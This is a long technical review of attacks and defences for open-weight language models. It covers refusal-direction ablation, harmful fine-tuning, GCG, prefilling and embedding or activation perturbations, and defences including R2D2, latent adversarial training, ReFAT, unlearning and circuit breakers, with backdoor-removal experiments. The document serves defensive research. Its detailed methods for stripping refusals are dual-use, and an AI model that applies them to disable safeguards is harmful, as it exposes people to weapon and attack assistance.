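# Defences against white-box attacks on open-weight AI models

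## What an attacker with the weights can do, and how a defence is scored

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are language models of this kind. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but a person who has the parameters can undo that training. A white-box attack uses the parameters or the values the model computes internally, whereas a black-box attacker can only type text and read the replies. Tampering means changing the parameters or the internal values in ways that weaken the safeguards, and tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives a stated kind and amount of tampering. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences in the past few years. Most disputes about them are about which attacks the testers tried and how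 they measured the outcome.

The parameters, or weights, are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Every layer of the network then computes new vectors, called activations, from the previous ones. Activations differ from one text to the next. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a quantity changes when the numbers it depends on change slightly. Let L(x, θ) be a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a wanted output, given input x and weights θ. The gradient of L with respect to θ shows how to change the weights to make the wanted output more likely, and developers use it to train models. The gradient with respect to x shows how to change the input to make that output more likely.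 Anyone who has the weights can compute both gradients and choose the wanted output.

A company that keeps its weights private can rely on more than the model's training. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's own interface (CTC Sentinel, 2026), so the company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts, and patch or withdraw a model that turns out badly. For example, OpenAI rolled back an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 that had made the model excessively flattering.

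None of this carries over to a downloaded copy, for reasons given in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A filter is a separate program, so a user who runs the model at home can leave it out. The developer receives no log of the conversation. Nobody can recall the copies either, and people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month when the paper was written. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves and has to survive changes to them. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a practical defence can at best make the work onerous.

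### Four families of attack

The mildest attack leaves the weights unchanged and looks for a better prompt. The attacker uses gradients to search for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply when added after a harmful request. The search needs the weights, but the string it produces is ordinary text. The search is also slow. The best-known method, GCG, searches separately for each request and runs the model many thousands of times per search. Tokens are discrete, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help.

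That difficulty goes away if the attack doesn't have to be text. Someone who runs the model can feed it embeddings that correspond to no text, or add a small vector to the activations partway through the network. Both are continuous, so the attacker can search over them directly with gradients, and the space of possible attacks is far larger than the space of prompts. Several defences rely on adversarial training, which means training a model on the worst inputs or perturbations that such a search can find. An attack on embeddings or activations lasts only as long as the attacker keeps intervening, and the larger space does not guarantee a stronger result. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a suite of attacks run on many open models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that in models of seven to eight billion parameters, perturbed embeddings raised harmfulness only mildly compared with attacks on the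 weights.

A third family of attacks exploits the way chat models represent refusal internally. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in activation space that largely governs refusal. Erasing that component made the models stop refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. An attacker can make the erasure permanent by editing the weights, which requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. The paper reported little effect on the models' other abilities.

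The edit is made once and applies to every request, but it can work about as well as attacks tailored to each request. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of test requests after the edit, compared with 79.5% under GCG, which runs a separate search for each request.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. According to the survey of this research in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for refusing from another that represents whether a request is harmful. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. A defence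 that protects one direction may leave others open to attack.

The fourth family, fine-tuning, is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Each update of the weights is called a step. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training. Ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo responsive to nearly any harmful instruction, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A similarly small set largely removed the safeguards of the open-weight Llama-2. Common harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a developer can do some of this damage by accident.

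Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and needs enough memory to do so. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA instead. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with B and A of width 8, LoRA trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, LoRA on harmful data was almost as effective for an attacker as full fine-tuning, reaching a mean harmfulness of 0.81 compared with 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the fine-tuning was malicious made a much larger difference. For one undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.85 over the malicious attacks and 0.35 over the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning.

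Unlike the first two families, editing and fine-tuning produce a new model, which the attacker can upload for others who have neither the skill nor the hardware to make one. Copies with the refusal direction removed are called "abliterated". Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards in late September 2026, according to a count by the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. That is a little under 1% of the 3,192,960 models listed on Hugging Face's *Models* page a month later. The number depends heavily on the definition. A report carried by the American public radio station WYSU (2026) gave over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, while *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced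 family relations between models and found more than 11,000 uncensored ones. Some models advertised as uncensored may still have safeguards, and several repositories may hold repackaged copies of the same model. Tech Against Terrorism says that abliterated versions of popular models appear within three days of release. It found no evidence that terrorists or extremists use such models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite objects to equating "abliterated" with "harmful", because refusals also block legitimate work such as investigating a hack.

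### Refusing and not knowing

A chat model learns a good deal of chemistry, microbiology and computer security from its training data. Ordinary safety training then teaches it a habit of declining certain questions about these subjects. An attacker who breaks that habit can draw out the knowledge without teaching the model anything.

The small size of the attacks is the best evidence for this. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten examples, the models answered harmful instructions of kinds absent from those examples, so the substance of the answers must have come from earlier training. Removing the refusal direction shows this even more clearly, because it involves no training and supplies no harmful answers for the model to learn from. On Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, where a model that consistently refuses scores 100, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 and an abliterated version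 scored about 3, according to CBS News. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 abliterated models in the test failed. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on the answer, and a model of eight billion parameters has much less knowledge than the largest ones.

The other property a defence can protect is the model's ignorance of the dangerous material, which leaves a compliant model with nothing to reveal. Developers can try to achieve this before training, by removing documents on the subject from the data (pretraining data filtering), or afterwards, with further training meant to remove chosen knowledge (unlearning). If this works, the attacker must find accurate documents and train the model on enough of them. He must also judge whether the result is right,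 which is hard for someone who wanted the model because he lacked the expertise.

Knowledge that seems absent from a model may still be in its weights but hard to elicit. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has repeatedly reversed the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. When the fine-tuning data contain too little information to explain what the model recovers, the knowledge was probably never removed. Even complete removal doesn't stop an attacker who supplies the documents. A model that was never trained on a subject can still answer questions about it from a textbook placed in its prompt, and an open-weight model can search the web through whatever tools its user attaches.

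Some harms do not depend on special knowledge. Writing a threatening letter, for example, takes only general fluency, which no developer wants to remove. Casper and colleagues use this distinction to interpret the existing studies, concluding that filtering out an entire scientific domain can give lasting protection, but filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. Developers have to rely on refusal, despite its weaknesses, for the harms that filtering does not prevent.

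### What the scores measure

The oldest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. A simple way to score replies is to search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as a success for the attacker. This method counts nonsense as a success, so Arditi and colleagues added a second model that classifies each reply as safe or unsafe.

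Test conditions can affect the results as much as the choice of judge does. One such condition is the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 7B answered 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. An attacker with the weights can change or remove the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model.

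StrongREJECT replaces the yes or no with a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, so a vague answer that technically complies scores low. A convincing answer can still be incorrect. An average of 0.5 over a set of requests could mean that half the answers were excellent and half were refusals, or that all of them were mediocre, so the average can't be read as the percentage of requests answered. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT as their main measure and say its automatic judge agrees with human raters more closely than any other available judge.

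The usual test of what a model knows is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and successful unlearning should push the score down towards that level without harming scores elsewhere. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that requiring a model to answer with only a letter suppresses refusal on WMDP questions. A model may therefore refuse every open-ended question about pathogens and still do well on WMDP, because it has the knowledge but declines to write it out.

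Papers on fine-tuning attacks often also report how many steps a safeguard survived. Casper and colleagues point out that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result in tests by other people is around several hundred steps. Part of the gap may come from the difference in units, since one step usually processes a batch of examples, and 10,000 examples in batches of 32 take only 313 steps. (Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps when they cite this passage, which makes the gap look larger.) The cost of a step also varies. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether getting the training data is the harder part for an attacker.

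All these numbers can mislead without a measure of utility, the model's performance on harmless tasks. Researchers commonly take it from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning whose questions have up to ten options. An invented example shows why it belongs beside the harmfulness score. Suppose two attackers tamper with the same model and obtain these results:

| | StrongREJECT | MMLU-Pro | WMDP |
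|---|---|---|---|
| Before tampering | 0.05 | 45% | 60% |
| After attack A | 0.80 | 44% | 59% |
| After attack B | 0.80 | 13% | 27% |

The two attacks are equal when judged by harmfulness alone, but only attack A has produced a dangerous model. It removed the refusals and left the rest of the model intact, so the model can use everything it knew to answer requests for dangerous technical help. Attack B damaged the model so badly that it does little better than guessing on either knowledge test. The model will answer the same requests confidently and in detail, but the details will mostly be wrong, so its answers would help a would-be poisoner no more than a made-up recipe would.

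Real attacks can also damage a model's general ability, as attack B does. When Hossain and colleagues let full fine-tuning maximise harmfulness with no other condition, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so their main results count only attacks that lower a model's score by at most a tenth. In the invented case, that puts the limit at 40.5%, which excludes attack B. But general utility is an imperfect guide, because an attacker with one narrow purpose could accept a model that has become bad at history and law. If the model had scored 59% on WMDP after attack B, the attack would deserve a second look despite the poor MMLU-Pro score.

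A defended model's utility also needs to be checked before anyone attacks it. If a defence cuts a model's MMLU-Pro score from 45% to 20%, the model may score low on harmfulness after tampering only because it can no longer answer anything well. Casper and colleagues note that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce general knowledge and fluency. A fair test therefore measures utility on the original model, the defended model, and the defended model after the attack, since comparing only the last two would miss any utility lost to the defence itself.

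## Adversarial training on prompts, embeddings and internal activations

Adversarial training adds an attack step to ordinary safety training. Before each weight update, an attack searches for a version of the request that the current model would answer, and the model then trains on that version. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. The best-known versions for language models date from 2024 and differ mainly in whether the attack alters the text, the embeddings or the activations of deeper layers.

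### Two nested loops

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The attacker picks the δ in S that raises the loss most, and the developer picks the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss.

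Training alternates between an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set S, the loop moves back to the nearest point in S. It then repeats these steps, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer loop updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. The inner loop must then run again, because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

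PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final losses were similar. They concluded that other attacks using gradients were unlikely to do much better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network scored 99.2% on clean digits but only 6.4% under a one-step gradient attack. Their adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Results were weaker on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, where accuracy under attack was 45.8% and accuracy on clean photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

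The inner attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against large one-step perturbations, the networks overfitted to those perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

A two-input classifier shows what a result of this kind guarantees. It computes w·x and outputs +1 if this is positive. Let w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 0.5), and let the correct label be +1. The margin is w·x = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the classifier is correct.

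Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.6. The most damaging change lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, which gives (0.4, 1.1) and a margin of −0.3, so the classifier is wrong. If the limit of 0.6 instead applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the most damaging change is directly against w. It reduces the margin by 0.6 × √5, or about 1.34, to 0.16, so the classifier is still right. The change that succeeded under the first limit has a Euclidean length of about 0.85, so the second limit rules it out.

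The outer loop would change w to counter the first attacker. With w = (2, 0) the margin is 2, and the attacker can reduce it by at most 1.2, leaving 0.8. However, the classifier now ignores the second coordinate, which may have been useful on other examples. Robustness is also always relative to a stated set of changes, and this objective doesn't include changes to the weights. Someone who can edit the weights can change the 2 to −2, and the classifier will get the example wrong without any perturbation of the input.

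### Training against one prompt attack: R2D2

The inner loop is much harder for text because tokens are discrete and every search is slow. It is also unclear what S should contain. For images, S can be the changes that leave the content recognisable, but someone trying to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot can send any text.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced *HarmBench*, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. They reported that GCG, the gradient-based search for adversarial strings, needed 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to attack a single request to a model of seven billion parameters. Their own training run had 500 updates with eight attacked prompts in each, so starting every search from scratch would have taken 4,000 searches and more than 1,300 processor-hours.

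R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) reuses earlier searches for adversarial prompts. It keeps a pool of 180 prompts throughout training. For each update, it draws eight of them, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current weights, trains the model on them and returns them to the pool. It periodically resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The run took 16 hours on eight processors.

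The training loss has three parts. The "away" loss lowers the probability of the harmful reply that GCG targets, and the "toward" loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal. The third part trains the model on harmless conversations so that it stays useful.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that others had built from the same base model and that has little resistance to misuse. The attack success rates below cover 400 text requests. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model writes prompts in ordinary language and revises them after seeing the target model's replies. Neither attack needs access to the weights.

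| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt, an older gradient search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 stopped nearly all attacks that used GCG, the method it was trained against, and gave good protection against similar methods, but it made little difference to TAP. An attacker who could see the weights and used GCG would therefore have succeeded far less often than one who could only send prompts and used TAP. Mazeika and colleagues note that the gains were smallest for attacks unlike GCG and suggest that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

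The table also shows that the R2D2 model answered 14.2% of plain harmful requests but only 5.5% of those modified by GCG, so the attack made it more likely to refuse. The difference was larger for requests that came with a supporting document, where the model answered 48% when asked plainly and 21% under GCG. A plausible explanation is that the model had partly learned to recognise gibberish, which is common in GCG prompts but not in TAP prompts.

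The R2D2 model was slightly less useful than Mistral's own chat version of the same model. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's version.

### Moving the attack into the embeddings

Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the slow search over text by running the inner loop on embeddings, where PGD works much as it does on pixels.

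The CAT algorithm combines two losses. For the first, an inner loop adds a bounded perturbation δ to the embeddings of harmful requests to make a harmful answer more likely, and an outer loop trains the model to respond safely anyway. The second loss is computed on ordinary data and keeps the model useful. A variant called CAPO builds the attack into a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and it needs no separate data for this purpose.

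Xhonneux and Günnemann describe embedding attacks as orders of magnitude more efficient than searches over text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a more exact figure in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, from running both kinds of training on Llama-2 7B. R2D2, which searches over text, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while embedding training needed nine times as many, a difference of about 700-fold. Counting passes exaggerates the practical difference, because a processor can carry out many at once. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that their own method, which needs the same number of passes as embedding training, used about a thirty-sixth of R2D2's processor-hours.

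Training on embeddings took less compute and worked about as well. In the same experiments, GCG succeeded on 0.7% of requests against the R2D2 model and 1.9% against the embedding-trained one. PAIR, which neither model had trained on, succeeded on 6.5% and 3.0% respectively. These rates are far below the 48% that PAIR achieved in HarmBench, but the two papers used different judges and started from different models. Llama-2's chat model, used here, already resisted most PAIR attempts, with 17.7% succeeding before any further training.

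Xhonneux and Günnemann report that adversarial training on embeddings also makes models more robust to text attacks, but the reason isn't obvious. Replacing a token moves its embedding from one fixed point to another, and a small region around the original may contain no other token. Embedding training therefore uses inputs that don't correspond to any text, and it may leave out many possible prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) looks for an explanation in the theory of how models learn a task from examples in their prompt.

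Other recent work has returned, at least in part, to searching over text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two results from 2025. Fu and colleagues gave theoretical and experimental evidence that training on adversarial strings of one length protects against strings whose length is quadratically larger. If so, doubling the training length would quadruple the attack length covered, and developers could train on short strings, which take less compute to find. MixAT adds some text attacks to embedding training and gets better results than CAT and CAPO in a comparable running time. The improvement suggests that training on perturbed embeddings alone misses some of the effects of text attacks. Both results, like the 2026 theory, concern resistance to prompts, and these defences still depend on the attacker not changing the weights.

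### Latent adversarial training

An attack can perturb a model's internal activations in the same way as its embeddings. Training against perturbed activations is called latent adversarial training (LAT). The argument for LAT is that a network gradually turns the thousands of wordings that can express a request into a more compact and abstract representation. A tester searching through wordings may never find the one that triggers a failure, but perturbing the representation directly may trigger the same failure.

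To describe the method, split the network at some layer into a lower part f, which turns text x into activations f(x), and an upper part g, which turns activations into an answer. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The model reads a request and computes f(x).
2. The attack adds a vector δ to these activations, runs g(f(x) + δ), and uses the gradient with respect to δ to make the answer worse. PGD repeats this several times and keeps the length of δ below a limit ε.
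3. With δ held fixed, the developer updates the weights so that the model gives the right answer in spite of it.
4. The model also trains on harmless data without any perturbation, if the developer wants to protect its general ability.

The untargeted version of the attack is designed to make the correct answer unlikely, whatever replaces it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this version on images and text in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They perturbed activations during training because they wanted models to cope with failures the developer had not foreseen, and stated explicitly that they did not have an attacker with access to the activations in mind.

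The team began each experiment by planting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in the input. They then continued training on clean data in three ways: with perturbed inputs or embeddings, with latent adversarial training (LAT), and with random perturbations of the activations. The random perturbations were a control, to show whether LAT's search for a harmful direction was more useful than noise.

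Latent adversarial training (LAT) had its largest advantage on images. The team plotted accuracy on clean images against robustness and measured the area under the curve. LAT improved this area by 68% more than input-level training did for 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training, and by the same amount for backdoors triggered by a patch on the image. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of a picture, and about 1% in a test of classifying text that describes injuries.

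The results for text generation, which matter most for chat models, were mixed. Casper, Schulze and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on desirable and undesirable text with eight backdoors, then tried to remove the bad behaviour by training on 10,000 desirable examples. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another, although the backdoors were the same. Every method, including LAT, strengthened a backdoor under some settings. The team found LAT harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training, and sensitive to the choice of layer. They didn't test jailbreaks.

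### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful answer

Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted and tried it on jailbreaks. For each harmful request they had a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The attack looks for a δ that makes r likely and c unlikely, and the model then trains to make c likely and r unlikely with δ still in place. Written out, with P for the probability under the perturbed activations, the two losses are:

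- attack: −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))
- defence: −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

These losses oppose each other, but the attack no longer maximises exactly the loss that the defence minimises, as it did in Mądry and colleagues' method. The advantage of a targeted attack is that it focuses on the failure the developer cares about, whereas an untargeted attack may only make the model produce nonsense. In a direct comparison on Llama-3 8B, training against untargeted attacks protected the model about as well against some jailbreaks and much less well against others.

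Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four layers spread through the network, only at the prompt positions, and limited the size of the perturbation separately at each layer. They combined this with embedding training. The table gives their results for Llama-3 8B, averaged over three runs for the trained models. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's reply, which anyone running an open-weight model can do. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. MMLU is the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro.

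| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal, embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The protection extends to PAIR, against which R2D2 did poorly in HarmBench, and MMLU drops by about two and a half points. But a large part of the improvement comes from plain refusal training on the new data, which alone cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%. The table also has no Llama-3 model with embedding training only, so it doesn't show how much the latent part added. Sheshadri and colleagues did make that comparison on Llama-2, where adding LAT gave the best average robustness.

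The true success rates may be lower still. After reading the replies, the team estimated that in some cases most of those the automatic judge had marked as harmful were not actually harmful. With some difficulty, they also found prompts by hand that got past the trained Llama-3 model.

### Backdoors and unlearning

LAT had its clearest success against backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models in which another team had planted a secret keyword that switched off the model's safety training. They assumed that the developer knew roughly what bad behaviour to expect but didn't know the keyword. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had little effect on its own, and made the backdoor slightly worse in one model. When they added LAT, the same training worked against the backdoor in all five.

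The scores came from a reward model, a separate network that gives safer answers higher scores. For one of the five models, the average score with the keyword present was −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after preference training and +2.7 after preference training with LAT. Without the keyword, the two trained versions scored almost the same (4.4 and 4.3). This fits the argument for LAT well, because the training suppressed the keyword's effect without ever using the keyword. Misuse of open weights is a different problem, though, because here the developer was removing a behaviour from a model that nobody would modify afterwards.

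The same paper applied LAT to unlearning. The attack perturbs the activations so that the model can again predict text on the forbidden subject, and the training removes the knowledge despite the perturbation. In a test on the Harry Potter books, LAT lowered a score for familiarity with the story from 3.8% to 1.2% on questions in Spanish, where earlier unlearning methods had sometimes failed. The MMLU score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

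To remove dangerous knowledge from Zephyr 7B, the team combined LAT with two existing methods: gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict dangerous text badly, and RMU, which scrambles the activations that such text produces. They tested the model on the WMDP questions, on which guessing yields 25% and the original model scored 62.5% for biology and 43.2% for computer security. In the paper's only experiment with attacks on the weights, they then trained the finished model for up to 20 steps on the same two documents about the forbidden subject.

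| WMDP score after retraining on two documents | Without LAT | With LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 63.0% | 55.4% |
| Gradient ascent, computer security | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| RMU, biology | 50.3% | 43.0% |
| RMU, computer security | 35.0% | 31.0% |

Two documents can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. LAT slowed its return. Retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when LAT wasn't used, and 59.9% when it was. All four comparisons favour LAT, but they are noisy, with only three runs each. For RMU on biology, the standard errors are 5.8 and 7.4 points, about as large as the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues call the unlearning methods surprisingly brittle, and the attack was very small.

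### ReFAT: practising without the refusal direction

All the methods so far have to search for a perturbation at every update. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) avoids this search by targeting a known weakness, the refusal direction. It removes this direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway.

If r is a unit vector along the refusal direction and h is an activation vector, the perturbed activation is h − (r·h)r. The term −(r·h)r replaces the δ that LAT would have found with PGD. Calculating it takes almost no time, and its size depends on the model's activations, so the developer doesn't have to choose an ε.

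A model can satisfy this training either by basing refusal on many features, so that no single direction matters much, or by moving the decision to a direction that the training does not erase. The second outcome would give an open-weight model little protection, because an attacker can compute a new refusal direction from the finished model. This is a practical concern because there is evidence that models can have more than one refusal direction.

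### Does training on activations cover unforeseen attacks?

Adversarial training on internal activations should, in principle, protect a model against jailbreaks that its developer hasn't seen, because a jailbreak can only affect the model's answer by changing its activations. Suppose that a harmful request in plain wording produces the activations h, and that the model refuses for every set of activations within a distance ε of h. Then it will also refuse any jailbreak of that request that shifts the activations by less than ε, whether the jailbreak is in Latin, in code or in a style that nobody has thought of yet.

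The experiments give this some support. The image classifiers of Casper, Schulze and colleagues resisted 18 kinds of attack that they had never trained on. The language models of Sheshadri and colleagues resisted attacks as different as GCG and PAIR, although their training included no text attacks. The backdoor results are perhaps the best evidence, since a defender could hardly foresee a secret keyword.

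But the argument depends on ε, the limit on how far training can shift the activations, and nobody knows how this limit compares with the shifts that real jailbreaks cause. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limit by trying several values, and Casper, Schulze and colleagues say its size is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. Jailbreaks also tend to add text. Later layers can draw on the activations of the added tokens, whereas LAT only shifts the activations of tokens already in the prompt. These shifts may have much the same effect as adding tokens, but this is an assumption.

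The gap is wider for attackers who have the weights. They can add a vector directly to the activations and make it longer than ε, up to the point where the model's output stops making sense. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their refusal-trained models with six kinds of input, but not with the perturbed embeddings or activations that the models had been trained against. They mention such tests, and fine-tuning on a few examples, as ways to improve future evaluations.

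Deleting the refusal direction resembles a latent perturbation more closely, but it falls outside what LAT trained on. It acts at every layer and on every token, including those of the answer, while Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt, at four layers. The component it removes may also be longer than ε. ReFAT trains against this attack, at least for the direction it erases in training.

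No method described here simulates fine-tuning. LAT may still help a model resist small changes to its weights, because fine-tuning also works through the activations. If it changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output for an activation vector h changes from Wh to Wh + ΔWh, and the added term has the same form as the δ that LAT trains against. This would fit with the slower return of dangerous knowledge in the unlearning tests. But if the model withstands the first few steps of fine-tuning, the attacker can take more, and each one alters the same weights that hold the learned resistance. In those tests, a few steps on two documents undid more than half of the unlearning on average, even with LAT. Hossain and colleagues have since run longer fine-tuning attacks on released LAT and ReFAT models.

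## Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states behind harmful answers

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks that its developer can simulate. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that needs no simulated attacks. They argued that although many prompts might get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the activations behind the explanation do not depend on the prompt. If training scrambles those activations, the model should be unable to complete the answer, whatever the prompt.

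A model also writes its answer one token at a time, so an attack has to keep working until the end. A circuit-broken model may refuse from the start, or begin to comply and then produce gibberish a sentence later.

### Representation rerouting

The main version of the method is called representation rerouting. The developer takes a finished chat model, keeps one copy frozen, and trains LoRA matrices in a second copy. Both copies read the same text. Let h be the activations at a chosen layer of the frozen copy, and h′ the activations at the same place in the copy being trained. There are two losses:

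- rerouting loss, on harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))
- retain loss, on harmless text: ‖h − h′‖

Here cos(h, h′) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a harmful sentence gives h = (3, 4). Training begins with identical copies, so h′ is also (3, 4) and the rerouting loss is 1. If training turns h′ to (4, 3), the loss falls to 24/25, or 0.96. At (4, −3) the vectors are at right angles and the loss is 0. Turning h′ further would make the cosine negative, but the loss would stay at 0, so it does not push h′ past a right angle. The retain loss penalises any change in the vector's direction or length on harmless text.

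The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting loss and the retain loss. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Llama-3 8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps, so the rerouting weight fell from about 10 to 5 while the retain weight rose from about 0 to 5. Early training therefore mostly disrupts the harmful activations, and later training gives more weight to preserving the rest. The run took 20 minutes on one A100 processor, while R2D2 had needed 128 processor-hours.

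Zou and colleagues used a model without safeguards to write the harmful requests and answers, and removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench test requests. The harmless data came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, and XSTest, a set of safe questions that models often refuse by mistake.

If a model already refuses well, a harmful request may put it into a refusing state, and the training would then scramble the wrong activations. The team therefore included harmful answers without the requests that had prompted them. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the harmless data so that training would preserve the model's existing tendency to refuse.

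Protection also depends on which harmful text is used in training. Models trained on a single category of harm were well protected within that category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, gave more protection against other categories than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. The developer therefore has to foresee the kinds of answer to prevent, though not the prompts that might produce them.

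### The original evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested two models on HarmBench and checked the automatic judge's verdicts by hand. Their embedding attack adds vectors to the request and adjusts them with gradients until the model is likely to begin a compliant reply. Their activation attack compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction that separates them, then shifts the activations along it.

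| Attack success rate | Mistral 7B | With rerouting | Llama-3 8B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
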